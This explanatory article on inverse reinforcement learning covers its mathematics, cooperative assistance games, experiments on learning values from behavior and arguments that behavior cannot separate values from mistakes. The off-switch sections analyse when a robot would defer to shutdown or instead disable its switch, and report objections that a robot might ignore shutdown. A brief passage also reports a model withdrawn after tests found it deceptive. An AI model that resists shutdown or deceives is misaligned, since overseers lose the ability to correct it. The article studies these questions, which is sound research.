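# The claim that inverse reinforcement learning lets AI infer human values from behavior

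## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what has been claimed for it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the goals of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or another machine, from a record of its behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and researchers have since used IRL mostly to build robots, predict traffic and model behavior. Since about 2014, Russell and others have also proposed it as a way for machines to learn what people value. Popular accounts often shorten that proposal to "AI learns our values by watching us", and researchers disagree about how accurate that summary is.

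### Reinforcement learning run backward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the agent. Through trial and error, the agent gradually works toward a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Chess suits the method because the reward is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, gives it as 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder because the person writing the reward function has to list everything that matters on a road and then, as Alexander noted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

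Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the input and output of reinforcement learning. The programmer supplies recorded behavior, usually with a description of how the environment responds to actions, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. The algorithm takes recordings of earlier drivers on the ramp and estimates how they traded safety against speed.

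According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued in 1998 that learning the drivers' reward function is better than copying their policy, because a reward function transfers better. A small change in the road can make a copied policy useless, but the drivers still care about safety and speed, and a program that has learned these preferences can work out new behavior for the new road. Russell also suggested that IRL could supply models of human and animal behavior, which are hard to specify by hand.

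Two years later Russell and his collaborator Andrew Ng turned the problem into algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behavior is optimal, so that no other policy would earn the agent more reward. Under that assumption they could describe every reward function that fits a given policy. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function R fits if and only if, for every action a,

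(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving from state to state when the agent follows its policy, and P_a holds the same probabilities when it takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. So the inequality requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, increases this expected total.

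### Coffee or tea

Suppose a person can choose coffee or tea each morning and always chooses coffee. Today's drink doesn't affect what is available tomorrow, so all later rewards cancel out of the inequality, leaving R(coffee) ≥ R(tea). Written as (coffee, tea), the rewards (1, 0), (0.2, −0.7) and (0, 0) all satisfy it. The first two mean that she prefers coffee, while the third means that she is indifferent and happens to pick coffee every day.

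Ng and Russell called this surplus of answers degeneracy and dealt with it by adding a rule, which they presented as a heuristic, for choosing among the rewards that fit. Their algorithm picks one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with an adjustable penalty on large rewards that pushes most states' rewards toward zero. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, the rule returns (1, 0) for the coffee drinker. It rejects (0, 0) because coffee has no margin under that reward. The answer is sensible, but her behavior fits the other two equally well.

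In practice, researchers have only a finite record of a person's behavior, not her complete policy. Ng and Russell wrote an algorithm for this case. It starts with a guess at how much weight the agent puts on each feature in a list. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then adjusts them so that the observed behavior scores higher than every policy computed so far. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the procedure takes a lot of computation.

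A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Strictly speaking, rewards are not identifiable from a policy in one environment. Amin and Singh argue that part of this failure is only a matter of notation. They call this part representational ambiguity, and it is harmless because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change how a rational agent behaves in any environment. For example, (0.2, −0.7) is (1, 0) multiplied by 0.9 with 0.7 subtracted, so the two pairs describe the same person in different units.

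Amin and Singh put (0, 0) in the same category, though it fits slightly less well. An agent that is indifferent to everything could do anything, so no experiment can rule indifference out. They set the case aside on the practical ground that people who study an agent usually believe it wants something.

Amin and Singh use "experimental ambiguity" for the uncertainty about rewards that comes from seeing the agent in too few situations. For example, the coffee drinker's kitchen never stocks juice, so the rewards (1, 0, 0.6) and (1, 0, −5) for coffee, tea and juice both fit years of mornings. They predict different choices only on a day when the coffee has run out and somebody has bought juice. More observation can resolve this ambiguity. An experimenter could offer her a choice between juice for certain and a lottery between coffee and tea, and vary the odds. If she is indifferent when the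 lottery gives coffee six times in ten, then juice is worth 0.6 on a scale where tea is 0 and coffee is 1. Amin and Singh's algorithm runs this kind of test on all the states at once, and the number of experiments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision wanted.

They also measured how inaccurate the inferred rewards can be when the agent is observed in only one environment. Their simulated agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They ran Ng and Russell's margin rule on more than a thousand combinations of maze and penalty setting, observing the agent in a single maze each time. Even with the best combination, the inferred reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

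Amin and Singh's solution requires an experimenter who can rearrange the agent's world at will, which they concede is unrealistic. Less control may be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent chooses optimally in every environment, and this assumption matters more for inferring human values. Adding environments does not address suboptimal behavior, which, Alexander notes, Ng and Russell had already listed as an important open problem.

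### What economists had already tried

Economists worked on this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from choices: someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another has revealed that she prefers the one she bought. Economists who use revealed preference to judge whether people are better off have traditionally also assumed that people choose rationally, which *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) calls "the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". Ng and Russell made the same assumption, and Russell noted the similarity to economics in a short essay for the website Edge.

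Behavioral welfare economics studies what to do when choices contain mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin wrote in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that people take actions they would not take if they could fully assess the consequences, and that economists cannot rule out that such mistakes are common in the areas they care about. An economist who accepts this has to decide which choices to discount. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, offer a way to avoid that decision. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Coffee ranks above tea for someone who always takes coffee, but if she takes tea on some mornings when there is coffee in the house, neither ranks above the other. Their criterion never overrules a choice, but it leaves options unranked in many cases where a ranking would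 be useful.

Dynamic discrete choice, a more technical part of economics, arrived at nearly the same mathematics as IRL without much contact between the fields. Widely used models in both fields give each option a probability of being chosen, with higher probabilities for better options. Rawat and Rust trace the formula for these probabilities through both literatures and find that researchers interpreted it differently. In the economists' models, people still choose optimally, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all of their reasons. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats the randomness as error, an assumption called noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. If the coffee drinker has tea one morning in ten, she may have had a sore throat that day or she may have chosen it by mistake, and for a choice this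 simple the formula assigns the same probabilities either way.

### How the claim reached the public

The link between IRL and AI safety dates from 2014. According to a 2020 profile in Quanta Magazine, it struck Russell that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience, but that left open how a machine could know what improves it. A few months later, he was discussing IRL with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent machines, when it occurred to him that a machine unsure of what people want could use something like IRL to find out.

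Russell explained the idea to a general audience in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. In his example, a domestic robot sees its owner get out of bed, grind up some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what she values in the morning. Retellings tend to omit that the robot's evidence includes the owner's apparent happiness as well as her actions. They also tend to omit Russell's qualification that he hoped for machines that learn most of human values "to the extent that our values are revealed in our behavior". He also wanted machines to learn from books, films and the web, which record people's attitudes to actions as well as the actions themselves. In the Edge essay he called humans "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed"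 and wanted machines to hold an extended conversation with people before taking any serious action.

Shorter versions of the claim spread more widely. A slide from a conference talk by Russell (2017) defines IRL as learning "a value function by observing another agent's behavior". An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, quotes him as saying that a robot should learn what people care about "from interacting with and watching humans". The last of the three principles for beneficial machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* is "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." In the 2020 Quanta profile, which includes the principles, Russell also says that human behavior is so far from rational that reconstructing the preferences beneath it could be very hard, and that preferences change. Without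 those caveats, the last principle is easy to read as a promise that watching people is enough.

The word "values" has also caused some confusion. Russell mostly uses it to mean whatever people want, from coffee to their children's safety. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he complains that people mistake the project for an attempt to give machines ethics so that they can settle moral dilemmas.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the claim in its moral sense in her sceptical December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She described IRL as the path that many people in AI alignment found most promising, in which the machine observes humans and infers "their preferences, goals and values". She counted among its successes robots that learned backflips from people who compared short clips and picked the better attempt. That work is more properly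 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against a reward function learned from people's judgments of outputs. The slip matters a little because judging which of two backflips looks better provides a different kind of evidence from doing a backflip.

Mitchell doubted that such methods would work for values like kindness or truthfulness. People want an assistant to be truthful, but they also want it to protect privacy and avoid insults, and she thought machines would first need humanlike concepts, which they lacked, to learn such values. This part of her argument is dated, because language models can now discuss in detail when leaving something out is kinder than saying it. She also mentioned in passing that people often act against their values, a problem that remains as models get more capable.

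### Three readings of the claim

People who say that IRL lets AI infer human values from behavior may mean any of these:

- (a) IRL can recover a reward function good enough for a narrow task.
- (b) Behavior, with added assumptions and with dialogue between people and machines, can teach a machine much of what people value.
- (c) Behavior alone reveals human values.

The evidence for (a) is good. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced maneuvers from a reward function over 24 features, which researchers had inferred from an expert pilot's flying. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. These successes are weaker evidence about values than they might seem, because a helicopter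 can fly well even if the inferred reward function misrepresents what the pilot wanted. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

Russell's position in the interviews and the essay is close to (b). The strength of that claim depends on its assumptions and where they come from.

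Taken literally, "AI learns our values by watching us" is (c), which requires much more than getting a helicopter to fly well. The reward function would have to be identifiable from the policy without any assumption about how well the person chooses. Even the modest conclusion that the coffee drinker likes coffee at least as much as tea depended on assuming that she is rational, as well as on observing what she drinks each morning. Without that assumption, a lifetime of choosing coffee is also consistent with preferring tea and choosing wrongly every day.

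## The case that behavior can teach machines what people value

In the usual way of building AI, which Russell calls the standard model, a person writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks nobody can write a complete and correct objective for a capable machine acting in the open world. A machine with an incorrect objective could do harm by achieving it, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for and his food and daughter turned to gold. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell proposes building machines that have to learn what people want as they operate.

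In *Human Compatible* he reduced the proposal to three principles, which Quanta Magazine reprinted:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Even staying in working order matters only insofar as it helps people.
2. The machine starts out unsure of those preferences.
3. Whatever the machine learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

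Russell uses "behavior" broadly. In his 2023 talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he included commands, prohibitions and rewards in the term, as well as the written record. By that definition, a machine that reads a letter of complaint is learning from behavior. This makes the principle much easier to defend than the popular version, in which the machine only watches people.

### Assistance games

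The formal model behind the principles is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward function, which she knows and the machine does not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and gave it the same name, usually shortened to CIRL. They wanted to fix two flaws in ordinary IRL.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two flaws. The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself every morning. This can be fixed by making the robot's objective her reward, so that it is rewarded when she gets coffee. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that she ignores the robot and makes her coffee as efficiently as she can, which is a poor way to teach. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee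 is and explained what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and if it asked her about the button with the steam symbol.

In the game, the person and the robot act in the same world, and the person's reward function determines the reward they both receive. The robot starts with a list of reward functions she might have and a probability for each. In every round, both see the current situation, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot then updates its probabilities.

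An example from the paper shows why a person has reason to teach a robot what she values. She and the robot make paperclips and staples, and the robot doesn't know how much she values each, only that the two values add up to 1. She goes first and can make any two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that began with all values equally likely would then learn that she prefers paperclips, but not by how much. Its best guess would be to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50.

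The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, so nobody has to program either behavior. It also gives the robot a reason to ask questions whenever an answer could change what it does next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. When the demonstrator took the best route for herself, the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. When she chose a route designed to teach, she passed through both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the reward improved.

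The model generously assumes that the person knows her own reward function exactly, although Russell said in the 2023 talk that people don't know their own preferences about situations nobody has experienced. The best solution also requires that she and the robot could agree beforehand on what her actions would signal, and the authors acknowledge that a real system would face coordination problems. The model originally assumed that she was rational too, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't require this. In their solutions she still teaches the robot through her actions, and it earns her more reward by interpreting them as teaching. But the robot still needs some model of how her actions depend on her preferences.

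### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same framework to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. Quanta's version of the example has a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her. If every value in that range is equally likely, its options compare as follows:

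- Booking at once is worth +10 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Proposing the booking and letting Harriet decide is worth +18. Six times in ten the room is worth having, by 30 on average, and she agrees. The rest of the time she refuses and gets 0, so the average is 0.6 × 30.

Asking beats booking by 8 on average because it avoids the four cases in ten where booking would have left her worse off by an average of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person decides rationally, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to its plan helping her and some to its plan harming her.

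The result depends on Harriet deciding well. If she were wrong one time in ten, regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth 15.4. If she were wrong one time in three, asking would be worth about 9.3, and Robbie would do better to book without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

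It also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure the booking will help gains nothing by asking, and if Harriet sometimes makes mistakes, it loses by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in a version where the person first communicates her preferences, unless she is fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply add more uncertainty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified was also less useful, and the loss grew with the number of options it had. Another limit they point out is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it could learn about her preferences some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

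The off-switch result is attractive because the robot needs little information about Harriet's values. A robot that can't tell whether a hotel room is worth −40 or +60 to her defers to her because it is uncertain. Russell's proposal is meant to make a machine safe before it has fully learned her values, so that people can correct it while it learns.

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research center, describes two objections in his summary of *Human Compatible*. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the reward may ignore an instruction to shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a robot will eventually learn all it can and then behave like a machine with a fixed objective. Shah thinks both objections matter only if the robot's beliefs are wrong, because a robot that had learned correctly would know that people don't like being killed. Russell answers in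 the book that the machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about human preferences, so that evidence can always change its estimate. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation. Either way, the robot can start out ignorant, but its inferences from behavior must eventually be roughly right.

### What Russell concedes

Russell argues that inferring preferences from behavior could be hard because nobody can calculate which action is best over a lifetime. People instead pursue vague long-term goals through nearer ones, attend mostly to what is in front of them, and never think of most of the alternatives. Shah, for example, was writing his summary without having considered becoming a fireman, so an observer can't conclude that he compared the two and preferred writing. Russell proposes a research program in which psychologists, neuroscientists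 and AI researchers would work out how preferences give rise to behavior. If the third principle depends on that research, behavior has to be combined with knowledge from other sources.

People can supply some of that knowledge directly. Quanta describes work by Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin, in which robots learned to do tasks far better than the people who had demonstrated them. The researchers ranked the demonstrations from worse to better, and the algorithm searched for what increased as the performances improved. The robot could use the ranking to recognize poor attempts, which would have been hard to do from the demonstrations alone.

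Russell also concedes that preferences change, and that a machine could change them to make its own job easier. He thinks recommendation algorithms already do this by nudging users toward tastes that are easier to predict. He suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. But machines would have to infer those from behavior too, and people probably reveal them less often than ordinary preferences, such as a taste for coffee.

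Russell tells critics who ask whose values he would install that he doesn't propose to install any single value system. In the passage from *Human Compatible* that Noema reprinted, he suggests that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary, while treating every prediction as uncertain. That answers the charge that he would impose his own values but leaves open what a machine should do when people's preferences conflict. Russell told Noema that somebody has to make such trade-offs whether or not AI is involved. According to Shah, Russell admits in the book that the obvious rule, counting everyone's welfare equally, would lead a household robot to go off and help worse-off people in Somalia, so nobody would buy one.

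Russell also rejects the idea that a machine could become aligned with people by imitating them. In the 2023 talk he concluded that "Imitation learning is not alignment," because many human goals depend on who achieves them. A machine that copies someone's goal of mitigating climate change is helping, since it doesn't matter who does it. But a machine that copies the goal of drinking coffee or ruling the universe would try to do those things itself.

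Russell hasn't become more optimistic about how much machines will learn since 2023, when he predicted that they would always have considerable uncertainty about human preferences. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, and Russell discussed the decision in an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he called machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal. He said that he regretted the term he had first used in 2014 for aligning machines' goals with people's, and that it was a mistake to think of alignment as something developers do once before leaving the machine to run.

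### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In the best-known recent demonstration, *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether IRL could detect and reproduce a difference between two groups of people in a moral value, altruism. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

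Players had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as they could. A second chef, on the other side of the kitchen, had to walk further for onions and called for help whenever it passed a shared counter empty-handed. Players didn't know this chef was a bot. Leaving an onion on the counter helped the other chef but took up the player's time. In the first round, White players shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino players shared 0.24. The difference between the groups was smaller than the variation within them, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28.

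The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when it went into the player's own pot or onto the counter. For each group, they trained a neural network to score situations in the game, adjusting it until an agent that maximized the score behaved much as the players had. Both resulting reward functions gave a high score to onions in the player's own pot. With that score set to 1, the other chef having an onion scored 0.08 in the reward function learned from White players and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino players.

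Next, Oliveira and colleagues applied the reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts in which sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it, more steps, or about the same number. The ratio of the average reward for sharing to the average reward for cooking was higher for the Latino-trained agent in every layout. Russell gave this kind of transfer in 1998 as a reason for learning rewards instead of copying policies.

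In the final test, an agent and a poorer neighbor both had regular expenses and occasional income. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit. The Latino-trained agent donated more often.

The researchers supplied a lot of this by hand. They chose the nine features that the networks used to describe the game, including whether the other chef had an onion, so the agents never had to discover that another person's situation might matter. For the donation task, they also decided that onions and money both count as resources. They changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource", kept the learned values, and added a penalty for running out of money. An agent that puts a value of 0.27 on its neighbor having money will tend to donate more than one that puts 0.08 on it, so the result is not very surprising.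 No people played the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more. The researchers acknowledge this and mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving custom.

The researchers also acknowledge that they measured only behavior, not what players believed or intended. A player who kept every onion may not have cared about the other chef or may not have noticed its calls for help, and the recordings would look the same. Players who received onions from the bot in the second round also shared significantly more in the third, while players who received none barely changed. A reward function learned from the third round would probably have been different, though a minute of play seems unlikely to have changed anyone's values much. Gender complicates the comparison too, because men shared more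 than women, and 78 percent of the White group was female, compared with 52 percent of the Latino group. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but they sorted the training data by group alone, so the learned values may partly reflect gender.

The press accounts were simpler. The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced that "AI could learn cultural values by observing human behavior". It quoted the senior author, Rajesh Rao, as saying that companies could potentially tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) presents the donation result as a sign that AI can carry learned tendencies into new contexts, but adds that the researchers don't claim AI can fully replicate human moral reasoning. Both universities called for more research, but neither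 mentioned that the researchers themselves had made the link from onions to money.

The experiment is good evidence for reading (a), the claim about narrow tasks. It is some evidence for (b), which combines behavior with added assumptions and dialogue, but it tested only one kind of choice in one game and included no dialogue. It doesn't support (c), that behavior alone reveals human values, because the researchers decided in advance which features could matter to a player, and their training method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes noisy rationality.

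## The case that behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The cooking-game study used short recordings of play, which leaves open whether the researchers' assumptions would still matter with far more data. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored this question with a thought experiment. A machine with unlimited computing power is given a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle. He thinks the problem is still wide open, and would be very hard to solve even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

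If the machine only has to match an expert, IRL works well, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people will also want machines that make better decisions than any expert they could learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person repeats her mistakes. To improve on her, the machine has to separate those mistakes from the rest of her behavior. IRL does this with a model of her errors, which Christiano therefore calls "the main affair".

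Christiano thinks that simple error models like noisy rationality are good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A machine can't learn a better error model just by fitting more data, because predicting decisions more accurately doesn't show which ones were good. Asking what the human brain is optimizing doesn't help either. He suggests that the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

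Rohin Shah included Christiano's essay in a series on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. In the next essay in the series, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks whether a machine could learn both a person's biases and her reward function from the same behavior. Shah summarizes the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

### Four explanations of a cup of coffee

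Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, made that answer precise. They describe a person with two parts. R is her reward function, and p is her planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy, with all its biases and limits. If π is her policy, then

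p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows a person's complete policy π, so watching her for longer would add no information. The machine still has to work out her reward function R and her planner p, which maps rewards to behavior, and every planner-reward pair that produces π fits the evidence equally well.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function.

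They call the proof trivial themselves, but the theorem means that behavior doesn't rule out a single reward function. For the woman who drinks coffee every morning, at least these four explanations are available:

| Explanation | Reward for (coffee, tea) | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee and chooses well | (1, 0) | Takes the better drink | Coffee |
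| She prefers tea but acts from habit | (0, 1) | Takes coffee regardless | Tea |
| She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine | (0, 0) | Takes coffee regardless | Either |
| She dislikes coffee and always chooses the worst | (−1, 0) | Takes the worse drink | Tea |

All four predict the same mornings. Amin and Singh's lotteries don't help here, because a woman with the opposite preferences who always chooses the worst option would answer every lottery exactly as the first woman does. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) generalizes the problem. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record has at least a one-in-two chance of error in one of them, however long the record is.

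Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much reward a wrong guess could lose, and take the answer from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They measure the loss as regret, the difference in reward between the best policy and the one followed. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1 and a machine has to bring the woman one drink. If it always brings coffee, then in the worst case coffee is worth −1 to her and tea is worth 1, so its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it flips a coin, it loses 2 half the time in the worst case, so its expected regret is 1. It can't guarantee a lower expected regret, because favoring either drink raises it if she prefers the other.

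Everitt and colleagues proved the general result that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum regret. Without assumptions about the person's planner, a lifetime of observation gives the machine no better guarantee than flipping a coin before observing anything.

That is a worst case, and most people would dismiss the fourth woman immediately, but doing so requires judging some planners more plausible than others. The machine can't get that judgment from her behavior, so it needs another source.

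### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, is the standard response to theorems like Armstrong and Mindermann's first one. Their main contribution is an argument that the rule fails to separate values from mistakes.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Any pair that fits the woman's behavior already contains her policy, because one short instruction, "apply p to R", recovers it. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

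- A planner that follows π regardless of reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

If the shortest program for everything the woman would ever do were a billion characters long, each of these pairs would need the same billion characters plus a few more lines. A machine that accepted the first pair would conclude that nothing it did could matter to her. It would conclude from the second that she already does exactly what she wants, and from the third that she never does what she wants.

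Something like the second pair also appears in ordinary IRL. Rawat and Rust point out that in the standard models, an analyst can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The resulting model fits her behavior perfectly, but those numbers generally aren't her true rewards, and they can lead to wrong predictions if her environment changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider reversed values. If a planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behavior, then so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward function as its negative. The first and fourth coffee drinkers are an example. "Choose the larger of 1 and 0" is about as long as "choose the smaller of −1 and 0", so a preference for short programs hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

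Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of human behavior is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations used to build the absurd pairs, such as finding the largest number in a list, add little length. These operations add little in ordinary programming languages, but how much a reasonable language may let them add is a matter of judgment.

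Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgments about what counts as a mistake, is more complex than the absurd ones. This is their Conjecture 9, and their case for it is informal:

- A sensible pair has to describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The pair would have to account for the size of the effect, and for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
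- It also has to take sides where people disagree. Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
- People have been studying human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates values from mistakes.

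This part seems hard to make rigorous because, as the paper notes, a formal definition of the sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the first absurd pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd pairs could split the complexity in any required proportion. Shah is more cautious about extending the result. He notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and treats it as only suggestive about regularization, the penalties that machine-learning researchers use to discourage needlessly complex models.

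### Objections

NIPS (2018) published three anonymous reviews of the paper. One reviewer praised its quality and originality. Another complained that it made strong claims about people without testing any, and argued that existing methods perform well enough even though nobody expects them to recover the true reward. The second objection is a fair defense of narrow applications like the helicopter, but it doesn't answer Christiano's concern about machines that have to outperform the people they learn from.

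The third reviewer argued that the regret theorem wasn't new, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and that adapting it had taken little work. The reviewer thought the simplicity result was novel and important but wanted more rigor. The submitted version assumed that human biases are complex even given the policy, and its proof depended on a constant that might be large. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer on the first point.

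The size of that constant matters. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. If the absurd pairs were 20 bits longer than the sensible one, the sensible one would be about a million times as probable as any of them. If the sensible pair were 20 bits longer, the odds would be reversed. Showing that the absurd pairs are almost as simple as the sensible one therefore doesn't show that they are more probable, and the argument against Occam's razor depends heavily on the unproved conjecture.

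A critic of the paper has argued that it proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and absurd pairs of the two can also fit that history. For example, the universe could have begun empty, with a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Yet most people think simplicity is a good guide in physics.

Armstrong answers the comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. An astronomer who believed it would still predict eclipses correctly, so for practical purposes it doesn't matter which theory she uses. Two planner-reward pairs can also make identical predictions, but it matters a great deal which one a machine adopts, because the machine will bring the woman coffee under one and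 tea under the other.

This reply isn't quite complete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which a list of events doesn't show. But a policy already specifies what the woman would do in every circumstance, and it still doesn't determine her values.

The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence for Conjecture 9 mostly shows that the sensible pair is complicated. They need to show that it is more complicated than the simplest way of generating the same behavior. If people act as they do because something like a planner in their heads is pursuing something like a reward function, the sensible pair might itself be the simplest way. The absurd pairs would then have to contain it, which would make them slightly more complicated.

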